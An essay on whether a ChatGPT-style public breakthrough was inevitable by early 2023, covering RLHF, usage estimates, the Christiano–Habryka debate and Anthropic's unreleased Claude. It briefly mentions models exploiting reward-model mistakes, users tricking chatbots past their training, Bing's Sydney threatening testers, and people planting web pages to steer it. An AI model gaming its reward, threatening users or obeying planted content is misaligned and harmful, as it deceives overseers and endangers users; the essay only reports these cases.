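# Whether a ChatGPT-style public breakthrough was inevitable by early 2023

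## What happened in November 2022 and what "inevitable" can mean

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that holds a conversation in ordinary written language. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described the release as a research preview. It was free, and anyone with an email address could open an account. The underlying model came from GPT-3.5, a family of improved versions of GPT-3, and had finished training in early 2022, so OpenAI had the most expensive part of the system for most of a year before the release.

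Other companies had similar systems. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, written at the launch, mentioned two. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, had decided for safety reasons not to release its chatbot Sparrow, and Google was letting people try its model LaMDA only in a test environment. If OpenAI had waited, would one of these companies, or someone else, have had the same effect on the public by early 2023?

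OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to have much effect. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it in a short Twitter thread as an early demo. The company released a GPT-3.5 model for software developers the same day, and VentureBeat's *ChatGPT's 1-year anniversary* (2023) describes the chatbot as almost an afterthought. In a November blog entry, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quotes an account of a staff betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000.

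### The model and its training

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, and can produce whole essays by repeating these steps. Predicting text well across web pages, books and computer code requires considerable knowledge of grammar, facts and style, which is why a single model can translate, summarise and program. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, according to AIwire (2022).

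A model that predicts text well does not automatically do what its user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a request to GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced a list of further writing assignments, which was a plausible continuation of the text but useless to anyone who wanted a story. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, addressed the problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is further training on people's judgements of which answers are better. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

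Their procedure has three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 requests. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings by giving each answer a score. The difference between two scores is the predicted log odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other, so an answer that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73 per cent of the time. In the last step, the language model answered some 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores. The researchers also penalised the language model for moving too far from the first step's model, because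 a model trained only to raise its score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The contractors were a small group, and the requests came mostly from OpenAI's own customers, but other contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

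The amount of computing required matters more for the question of inevitability. The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a thousand trillion operations a second, kept up for a day), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. OpenAI published the method in March 2022, so any company that already owned a large language model could read how to turn it into an assistant with a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model.

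OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same procedure as InstructGPT but with different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies taken from chats with the model. OpenAI illustrated the improvement with a trick question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's reply accepted the premise and described him as very excited to be there, while ChatGPT's reply included the fact that he died in 1506. OpenAI also listed ChatGPT's faults, including plausible but false answers, wordiness and sensitivity to how the user phrases a question.

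### How many people used it

OpenAI's leaders announced that ChatGPT had reached one million users within five days, and Entrepreneur India's *Internet Sensation ChatGPT Crosses 1 Million Users In 5 Days* (2022) and many other outlets repeated the figure. It is the company's own count, and nobody seems to have disputed it.

The more famous figure, 100 million users by January 2023, came from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) explains that they based it on data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb and put daily traffic in January at about 13 million unique visitors. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives the monthly number as 123 million unique visitors, 116 per cent more than the month before. That implies 57 million for December, a figure that Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached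 100 million users in January* also cites from the UBS study. The estimate therefore counts visitors to a website, and one person with a phone and a laptop can easily be counted twice.

There are good reasons to think the figure of 100 million users is too high. The New York Times reported in early February, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. In a 19 February blog post, Willison (2023) called this much more reliable than the 100 million, since Similarweb extrapolates from data recorded by certain browser extensions. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February* gives 616 million visits for January, or about 20 million a day, which is four times the New York Times figure, and includes a disclaimer that its numbers are modelled. Press reports then confused visits with users. Wodecki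 repeats a figure of 266 million "total users" since the launch, which is the number Similarweb gives for visits in December. The safest estimate is that ChatGPT had tens of millions of users after two months, and 30 million is enough for the arguments that follow.

### Capability, product and public breakthrough

People arguing about whether ChatGPT was inevitable often confuse what the models could do with what a company sold or gave away, and with what the public noticed.

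The capability grew in steps. GPT-3 appeared in 2020. OpenAI released InstructGPT in January 2022, as Weights & Biases' *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue* noted on the day ChatGPT launched. On tasks where the answer had to stick to a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. ChatGPT was a further improvement of the same sort. Altman wrote in December 2022 that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited", though good enough at some things to mislead people about its quality.

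ChatGPT was more novel as a product than as a model. Before its release, people had mostly used OpenAI's models through an interface for software developers, and for much of the InstructGPT project the company had admitted users from a waiting list. ChatGPT put a plain chat window in front of the model and made it free to use. This was a nontrivial business decision, given that Altman described the computing costs as "eye-watering", according to MultiLingual. Fortune compared the launch with those of the iPod and the iPhone, neither of which was the first device of its kind.

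Public attention rose abruptly. Visits to OpenAI's website went from 18 million in November 2022 to 304 million in December, according to Similarweb data in Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits*. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering six months on either side of the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a little more than sixfold (their abstract reports a tenfold rise), and coverage focused more on experts, political leaders and the dangers of the technology. They do not claim to prove that the launch caused these changes. They also used "ChatGPT" as one of their search terms, which probably makes the increase look steeper than a search for "AI" alone would have.

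Traders' expectations also shifted. *The A.I. revolution is here* (Bove, 2023) reports a JPMorgan Chase survey in which more than half of traders named AI and machine learning as the force most likely to disrupt markets over the next three years, up from a quarter a year earlier.

Some of this attention went to other products. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines on ChatGPT and AI in December and 2,716 in February, and attributed part of the rise to new AI launches, such as Microsoft's relaunch of its search engine Bing using OpenAI's technology. Other companies' responses to ChatGPT added to the breakthrough. An equally good chatbot launched alone into a quieter market might have drawn less notice.

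Overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what the public has seen them do. By the autumn of 2022 it had become wide, which made a breakthrough possible, but somebody still had to build the product, pay for it and release it to the public.

### A version of the question that evidence can settle

Nothing that depends on a company's decision is inevitable in the strict sense. People usually use the word to mean that the outcome did not depend on one company, because others would have done the same thing soon afterwards. This replaceability comes in degrees. A claim of inevitability also needs a date, since almost everybody would agree that some chatbot would have reached the mass public by, say, 2030. The cut-off here is 31 March 2023, four months after the actual launch. That was enough time for a rival to release a finished system, but hardly enough to build one from nothing.

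A chatbot counts as ChatGPT-style if it handles requests on any subject, is free or nearly free, is open to everyone and is used by tens of millions of people. ChatGPT still qualified after OpenAI introduced a 20-dollar monthly subscription in February 2023, because the free version remained. The new Bing would not have qualified that month, because Microsoft was still limiting the chat feature to testers. To be a public breakthrough, a chatbot must also change what the public, investors and governments think AI can do.

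Because the breakthrough has to include mass use, a rival chatbot would have had to launch well before the cut-off. On the newspaper's figures, ChatGPT took about two months to pass 30 million users, so a rival that grew equally fast would have had to launch by the end of January 2023 to reach the same size in time. On the UBS figures, with 57 million visitors in the first month, a launch by the end of February would have been early enough. A chatbot launched in the last week of March would have come too late, even if it had been just as capable.

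The answer also depends on what one imagines in place of the real events, and three counterfactuals cover most of what people have in mind. In the delayed-launch case, OpenAI keeps to its earlier plans instead of rushing in November 2022, and nothing else changes. In the no-OpenAI case, the company releases no chatbot before April 2023 and all other companies act as they had intended. This second case is the proper test of whether OpenAI was replaceable, but it does not fully remove OpenAI's influence. Any outside developer with access to OpenAI's models could still have built a chat interface for them, and Microsoft's plans for Bing relied on OpenAI's technology.

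In the all-hold-back case, every leading laboratory could release its chatbot but keeps it private. Because this is a joint act, its effect is a poor guide to what one company could achieve by holding back alone. Someone can consistently believe that a breakthrough by March 2023 was very likely in the delayed-launch case, doubtful in the no-OpenAI case and improbable in the all-hold-back case.

### Why launches made in reply prove less than they seem to

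The most obvious evidence that OpenAI was replaceable is how quickly rivals followed. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* (2025) recounts that Google declared a "code red" and scrambled to release a chatbot named Bard. By early February, the Chinese search company Baidu was planning to release its own as early as March, which was within the cut-off. This speed may suggest, but does not prove, that Google or Baidu would have supplied the breakthrough at about the same time if OpenAI had stayed out.

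The conclusion does not follow, because ChatGPT was among the causes of those launches. It had shown that tens of millions of people wanted such a product and would tolerate its errors, and it had given a search company reason to fear for its main business. Without ChatGPT, those motives would have been absent. Fortune (2023) reports that Chinese companies had invested heavily in AI for a decade, that ChatGPT's success appears to have surprised the large ones, and that they then rushed to catch up. They already had the money and much of the skill, but little in that account suggests that they were about to launch.

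A rival's launch in response to ChatGPT therefore shows that it could launch, and how fast it could do so under pressure, but not that it would have launched unprompted. The speed also somewhat overstates the rival's normal pace, since companies give an urgent response staff and money that an ordinary project never gets. Bove describes Google as cutting through red tape to bring its releases forward, which it would not have done without ChatGPT.

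Evidence of what people intended has to predate 30 November 2022 or come from later testimony about their plans before that day. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model of about GPT-3's ability that would run on consumer hardware, and to do it soon, before the start-up Stability or someone else did. Willison reproduces the email from the court case between Elon Musk and Altman. It shows that Altman took competition in releasing models seriously two months before ChatGPT. But he was writing about a model for people to download, not a free chatbot that anybody can open in a browser, and his fear that competitors were about to act is weaker evidence than their own plans would be.

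## Whether another company would have done it: the two main views

One of the fullest arguments about whether ChatGPT was replaceable began as a dispute over whether RLHF research had been harmful. In January 2023, Paul Christiano (2023) published *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, which defended work he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and the start of 2021. Christiano works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, and he had helped develop RLHF for that purpose. Some of his colleagues thought RLHF had done more harm than good because it made language models profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, made this argument in the comments.

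Neither was neutral. Christiano had reason to hope that his research had not much affected the AI business, and Habryka had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. But both supported their views with mechanisms and numbers, and each conceded some points to the other.

### The case that OpenAI was replaceable

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's effect to "a big mismatch between people's perceptions of LM [language model] abilities and reality". Models had improved considerably since GPT-3, and most people had not appreciated how good even GPT-3 was. Then OpenAI trained a model to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to access, and it went viral. On this account, ChatGPT exposed an existing gap, so another good model in a convenient chat window would have had much the same effect. Christiano expected the gap to close eventually,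 probably with the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, if not before.

Christiano also thought that Habryka gave ChatGPT too much credit. Investment in AI also depended on OpenAI existing, on decisions by Google's leaders, on Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI and on the surprising success of the transformer, the neural network design behind all these models. Start-ups were already raising money at billion-dollar valuations. Christiano argued that if every such cause got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, together they would explain far more change than had occurred. He saw a lasting difference of outlook between them, since he tended to think that fundamentals matter more and Habryka thought that events are more contingent and random.

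Sociologists have a much older argument for the same conclusion. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries from histories of science and technology that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both designed a telephone in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that every generation has able people, and that once existing knowledge provides the components of an invention, several of them can combine those components.

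Robert Merton extended this argument in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had between four and nine. Merton added that many discoveries with a single discoverer would have been multiples, but scientists usually drop a problem when they read that a rival has solved it. By the same reasoning, the lack of an independent second ChatGPT is little evidence that no other company would have built one, because the first changed every competitor's plans.

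Language model training provides a good example of multiple discovery. Between September 2021 and January 2022, three groups separately presented models they had trained to follow written instructions: Google with FLAN, OpenAI with InstructGPT, and BigScience, a research collaboration organised by the company Hugging Face, with T0. Google and BigScience rewrote existing collections of language tasks as instructions and trained their models on the correct answers, without using RLHF.

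By the autumn of 2022, at least seven developers had models that followed instructions or held conversations. The developers themselves reported the dates and sizes below.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Google | September 2021 | 137 billion | Google's staff |
| T0 | BigScience | October 2021 | 11 billion | Anyone able to download and run it |
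| InstructGPT | OpenAI | January 2022 | 1.3 to 175 billion | Software developers with an OpenAI account |
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | 137 billion | Google's staff, and from August a limited group of outside testers |
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | March 2022 | Undisclosed | Software developers with an OpenAI account |
| Early Claude | Anthropic | Mid-2022 | Undisclosed | Not public |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | August 2022 | Up to 175 billion | Adults in the United States, on a website |
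| Character.AI | Character.AI | September 2022 | Undisclosed | Anyone with a web browser |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | 70 billion | Research participants |
| Flan-T5 | Google | October 2022 | Up to 11 billion | Anyone able to download and run it |
| BLOOMZ | BigScience | November 2022 | Up to 176 billion | Anyone able to download and run it |

This is good evidence that the components had spread well beyond OpenAI, but weaker evidence that several companies had something as good as ChatGPT. The number of parameters is a poor guide to quality, since OpenAI's contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3. T0, Flan-T5 and BLOOMZ had learned mainly from short tasks, such as summarising a passage, and had little training in long conversation. Christiano himself believed that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker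 than GPT-3.5. If he is right, only a few of these developers could have taken OpenAI's place by early 2023, which somewhat weakens his argument that OpenAI was replaceable.

### The case that the breakthrough depended on OpenAI

Habryka denied that ChatGPT's success was overdetermined, meaning that it had so many sufficient causes that removing one would have changed nothing. His simplest evidence was the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which he put at a year and a half in his comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. For the last ten months of that period, any software developer could pay to use a model that followed instructions, but nobody turned one into a mass product. Jasper, a start-up that sold AI writing tools, had paying customers, but far fewer than ChatGPT had users.

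A crude calculation shows roughly how strong the evidence from those ten months is. Suppose that rivals produce a breakthrough at some constant but unknown monthly rate, and that every rate is equally likely beforehand. After T months without one, the chance of one in the next t months is t/(T + t). A rival had to launch by the end of January or February 2023, which leaves two or three months. With T = 10, the chance is 17 per cent for two months and 23 per cent for three. These figures are probably too low, because the models were improving and more companies were entering the field, so the rate was unlikely to be constant. But anyone who thinks a rival's breakthrough was very likely by March 2023 has to explain why the rate was about to rise so steeply.

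Habryka's next argument was about who knew how to do RLHF. He said that no laboratory focused on building more capable AI had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he set aside because much of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano's history of the field largely supports this. Christiano began the work in 2017 under Dario Amodei, who persuaded him to collect feedback from real people rather than simulate it. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and started a larger team in 2018 to apply the method to language models. Christiano took over the team after Irving moved to DeepMind, and Jan Leike succeeded him in 2021. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

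Habryka overlooked Sparrow, which DeepMind had trained with RLHF by September 2022. But Sparrow still fits the pattern, because Irving was a senior member of the project. All three laboratories known to have used RLHF on a conversational model employed people who had worked on RLHF together. The three groups were therefore not very independent, and Merton's multiples require independent discoverers.

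Christiano replied that other people would have made the breakthrough. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if convinced that it mainly helped to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

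Even if Christiano is right about Schulman, this shows only that one OpenAI researcher could replace another. OpenAI's publication of the method is more relevant to whether another company could replace OpenAI, because it let rivals learn the procedure without hiring a former OpenAI employee. A rival still needed engineers who could make the procedure work, people to write and rank answers, and a manager who thought the result worth paying for.

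The last part of Habryka's case was the size of ChatGPT's effect, which he guessed was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, largely because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. When Christiano called this unreasonable, Habryka showed his arithmetic. He estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, assumed that such totals vary by about half from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to new products. The share due to new products was therefore $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8 to 20 per cent of that.

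Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting, and said he could probably accept $10 billion as an increase of 2 to 5 per cent in so large a total. He also corrected his own complaint that the causes add up to too much. When causes are independent, their variances add up, and variance is the square of the standard deviation (a measure of typical variation). If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². A product can therefore have a large effect without ruling out large effects from other causes.

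These figures are guesses, and another commenter thought the totals were much too high. If four large companies invested $50 billion each, the commenter calculated, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, when their entire workforces numbered between 100,000 and 200,000. Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading UBS's figure of 100 million users, which is itself probably too high. More importantly, we can infer little from the size of an effect about who else could have caused it. Christiano called replaceability "a huge correction term" and wanted to ask how many dollars of spending ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. If a rival would have triggered the same $10 billion of spending in February 2023, OpenAI brought it forward by about two months.

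### Whether a rival needed RLHF

How many companies could have replaced OpenAI depends partly on whether RLHF was necessary. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised training on good dialogues, which is the first step of the InstructGPT procedure. If so, any company with a strong language model and the money to pay writers could have made a similar chatbot. Habryka said the need for RLHF was the likely crux of their disagreement. He argued that good training dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that supervised training gives a company less control over what a model says, particularly when it wants to prevent controversial statements, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

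The blog Astral Codex Ten describes how this problem affects companies whenever they release a chatbot. Journalists try to trick the chatbot into saying something racist or otherwise offensive, and the company tries to stop them. This happened with ChatGPT too, despite its RLHF. The blog compares it to an experiment by the research group Redwood Research, which trained a story-writing model to avoid violence. The model became reluctant to describe violence, but people could always get around the training with clever requests.

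OpenAI's models for developers come closest to a direct comparison of RLHF with supervised training. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* cited OpenAI's documentation, which said the company had made text-davinci-002 by supervised training on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, by RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which the newer model was modestly but noticeably better. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, and thought ChatGPT qualitatively better at dialogue on the first day.

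The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so the two models may differ in data as well as training method. Also, text-davinci-002 had already benefited from human ratings, which OpenAI used to select its training examples, so a company that only had people write dialogues might have done worse.

Other evidence on whether a good chatbot needed RLHF is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the InstructGPT models to models of the same size trained only to imitate written answers. But *LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Meta and several universities, describes a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples without RLHF. It reports that people judged the model's answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65 per cent of cases. Interconnects' *The RLHF battle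 lines are drawn* also credits the volunteer project OpenAssistant with good chat models trained without RLHF, though it notes that one of them lacked safety filters. The LIMA model appeared in May 2023, and the model it was built on became available to researchers only that February, so the result shows what supervised training can achieve, not what a rival had ready in 2022.

Both sides then turned to Bing. When Microsoft opened its new chat feature to testers in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and threatened some of them and called itself Sydney, its internal code name. Willison's *19th February 2023* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen suspected the chatbot differed so much from ChatGPT because it lacked ChatGPT's RLHF. In Branwen's conjecture, Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI without that training, because OpenAI did not want to share its expensive feedback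 data, and Microsoft had then rushed the release to beat Google.

If Branwen was right, Sydney showed what a large company could make without RLHF. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had mattered a great deal. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix the chatbot, and offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training alone, Sydney's failures would remain substantially more catastrophic than ChatGPT's.

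Another commenter accepted Branwen's conjecture but thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, whereas text-davinci-002 and the LaMDA of early 2022 did not, and neither of those had RLHF. Habryka granted that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. Branwen added that Sydney also differed in being able to search the web, and that users were publishing pages for it to find so as to steer its behaviour. He also warned that average scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people are trying to provoke it, which limits what anyone can learn from comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003.

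Sydney is weak evidence for either side. Branwen was speculating from outside Microsoft. Sydney and ChatGPT also differed in underlying model, web access and development time, so nobody can attribute the difference in behaviour to RLHF alone. Viability also differs from public effect. Sydney's outbursts made news around the world, and Microsoft kept the product running with limits on conversation length.

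One commenter guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well they can prevent bad ones. This guess fits most of this evidence. If it is correct, Christiano was probably right that a chatbot with supervised training alone would have impressed the public almost as much, but Habryka was right that RLHF mattered, because it made a cautious company more willing to release one. RLHF would then have mattered least to start-ups with little reputation to lose, such as Character.AI. Commenters mentioned its chatbot as an impressive one that seemed to rely on supervised training and well-chosen prompts, though some thought it might use RLHF too.

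### Inventions, launches and dates

The lists of simultaneous inventions apply much better to the chatbot as a technology than to its launch. Ogburn and Thomas counted people who had an idea or built a device, not companies that decided to give it away or members of the public who took an interest in it. By November 2022 several developers had already built such a chatbot, and most of them were keeping their models from the public. Whether a company releases a model depends on its other businesses, its lawyers and its fear of embarrassment, which the state of knowledge does not determine.

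The lists also leave out discoveries that people could have made but missed. Dean Simonton (1979), in *Multiple Discovery and Invention*, argued that chance alone can explain the pattern of multiples. If the number of people who make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare, independent events) with mean m, the ratio of triple to double discoveries is m/3. Merton's 51 triples and 179 doubles imply that m is about 0.85. The probability that nobody makes a given discovery is then e<sup>−0.85</sup>, or about 43 per cent. This estimate is rough, and it is too high if announcing a discovery often stopped others from making it independently, as Merton believed. But a long list of multiples is compatible with a considerable chance that any particular discovery would have gone unmade for a generation.

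Merton's data offer even less support for the claim that a rival would have appeared by March 2023. Only about a fifth of his multiples occurred within one year of each other, and about a third were ten years or more apart. Modern AI companies read each other's papers within days and move much faster than most of the scientists on his list, so these intervals do not apply directly to them. But the intervals do show that a discovery can be inevitable in his sense and still arrive years later without its first discoverer.

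This is why a breakthrough could be inevitable even if its date was not. Suppose that without OpenAI, the average wait for a breakthrough after November 2022 would have been twelve months, with the same chance of one in every month. A breakthrough would then have had a 95 per cent chance of happening within three years, but only a 22 per cent chance within three months. Someone asking whether the public would ever notice AI would call that outcome inevitable, while someone asking whether it would happen by March 2023 would call it unlikely.

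Much of the exchange between Christiano and Habryka has this structure. One commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF had no net effect if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in science and engineering. He had always believed that someone would develop RLHF, and valued doing it early so that researchers could move on to harder problems. But the same reasoning applies to ChatGPT, since an early release can matter even if a later one was certain. Christiano and Habryka both estimated in weeks how much ChatGPT had hastened advanced AI.

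Christiano's remark about GPT-4 also helps less with the cut-off than it first appears. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 17 days before the end of the month. Even if it had astonished everyone, it would have needed to gain tens of millions of users several times faster than ChatGPT did. OpenAI at first offered it to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers on a waiting list, and without ChatGPT there would have been no subscribers. The remark also doesn't apply to the no-OpenAI case, because Christiano expected OpenAI to close the gap.

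Not everyone who followed the field expected GPT-4 to be a turning point. *GPT-4 prediction*, an online essay from before the model's release, forecast that GPT-4 would not be very useful and that people would use it about as much as OpenAI's existing products, and in similar ways. This forecast looks badly wrong today, but GPT-4 arrived in a chat product that already had a huge audience. We don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had released it only to developers, as it did with GPT-3, and an observer in early 2022 had some grounds for expecting that kind of release.

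### The facts on which the two views depend

The disagreement therefore depends on what companies were doing and how the public would have reacted. The delayed-launch case depends on OpenAI's plans. If the company already intended to release a public chatbot early in 2023, rushing the launch in November changed the date by a few months at most. If it planned to sell GPT-4 only to developers, the overhang would have lasted longer.

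In a scenario without OpenAI, Google matters most because it had large conversational models and more direct access to the public than any laboratory. Habryka's argument is strong if Google would have kept LaMDA restricted through the spring, and Christiano's is strong if Google was about to release it widely for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

It is also unclear whether releasing a capable model to the public was enough. Meta and Character.AI had both opened chatbots to the public by September 2022, and neither had anything like ChatGPT's effect. Christiano could attribute this to weaker models. But if those models were good enough, ChatGPT's success depended on product details or luck, and a rival's launch might also have failed.

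The two views also differ on how long one company could have delayed the breakthrough by keeping its chatbot private, as Anthropic did with Claude. If several companies were ready to launch, the delay could have lasted only until the next one did. It could have been much longer if the others were waiting for someone to prove that the public wanted such a product.

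## Anthropic's unreleased Claude and the claim that it bought a few months

A position between Christiano's and Habryka's is that a breakthrough was coming, but a company could still delay it for a while by keeping its chatbot private, and even a short delay was worth having. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acted on this view in 2022. Anthropic had a working chatbot called Claude before ChatGPT came out, and he decided not to release it. In February 2026, NDTV quoted him as saying of the decision that "probably the world gained a few months", on a podcast by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath.

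Amodei is not a neutral judge of his own decision. Whether his estimate is right depends on when Claude was ready and what would have happened if he had released it.

### From the first Claude to its release

Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), the company had around 40 people in April 2022, when it raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led that round. By the summer Anthropic had about 50 people.

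Accounts differ on when Anthropic finished the first Claude. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Perrigo says that training had just ended in the summer of 2022 and that ChatGPT appeared about three months after Amodei's decision, which puts the decision around the end of August. Other accounts date the first Claude to early 2022, specifically March. These dates may all be right, since a chatbot goes through several rounds of training and people can reasonably call any of the resulting versions the first. But the date matters a great deal for Amodei's estimate, because ChatGPT came out on 30 November, eight months after the end of March but only three after the end of August.

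The later date is better for this purpose. A company can have a trained model long before it has a chatbot it could release to the public, as OpenAI's long wait between training GPT-3.5 and launching ChatGPT shows. Perrigo's date is also the only one tied to a decision about release.

According to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic*, the company's staff discussed that decision on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Some employees wanted to wait because they feared that if Claude succeeded publicly, other laboratories would hurry to release their own chatbots and spend less time testing them. Amodei shared this fear. He kept Claude private and had the company continue its internal safety tests.

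After ChatGPT's release, Anthropic had much less reason to hold Claude back. A handful of companies, including the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo, tested Claude for some months, and Anthropic formally introduced it in March 2023. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, written in the summer of 2023, says Anthropic made Claude public in 2022, but this probably refers to early tests with partners, since the other accounts agree on March. Vox adds that only users Anthropic had approved could use the first Claude. The general public got access with the release of Claude 2 on 11 July 2023.

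Claude therefore came out before the cut-off, but not as a ChatGPT-style chatbot.

### Why Anthropic waited

On the podcast, Amodei said Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He had given Perrigo much the same reason two years earlier, saying he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and possibly more dangerous systems. He was less sure then that he had succeeded. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, "but it's not totally clear-cut." Perrigo points out that a race began anyway.

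*Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's March 2023 account of its thinking, explains that the company had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between it and the best publicly available systems had become smaller. In other words, Anthropic judged a release by how much it would add to what the public had already seen. A chatbot as good as Claude would have been a shock in August 2022 and was much less of one in March 2023. This also explains why Amodei called the situation of 2022 a "one-time overhang". After ChatGPT had given the public its first surprise at a fluent chatbot, no company could preserve that surprise by keeping a similar system private.

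All these statements date from after ChatGPT's release, when Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting its late arrival as principled. Nobody seems to dispute that Claude existed in 2022 or that Anthropic kept it private. The motive is harder to check, because a young company might also have waited because its chatbot was unreliable or it had no plan for a consumer product. Still, the explanation has stayed consistent since March 2023, and it fits the fact that Anthropic started to release Claude within months of ChatGPT's release, which had removed its stated reason for waiting.

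Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In this case, cooperating meant holding back a chatbot and betraying meant releasing one. Anthropic held back and OpenAI released, so Anthropic got the worst result, as the theory predicts for a player who cooperates alone. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

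The prisoner's dilemma fits the commercial side of the decision better than it fits the claim that holding back bought time. In the game, a player who cooperates alone loses out and achieves nothing, whereas Amodei believes that Anthropic's sacrifice benefited people outside the competition. The companies also did not have to choose at the same time. Anthropic could hold back and release Claude after another company had released a chatbot, which is what happened. Being able to change course meant that Anthropic had less to lose by holding back than a player in the textbook game, but it also meant that the policy could last only until the first company chose to release.

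### What Anthropic published anyway

Anthropic kept its assistant private but published the method it used to train it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the company, came out in April 2022, four months before Amodei decided not to release an assistant to the public.

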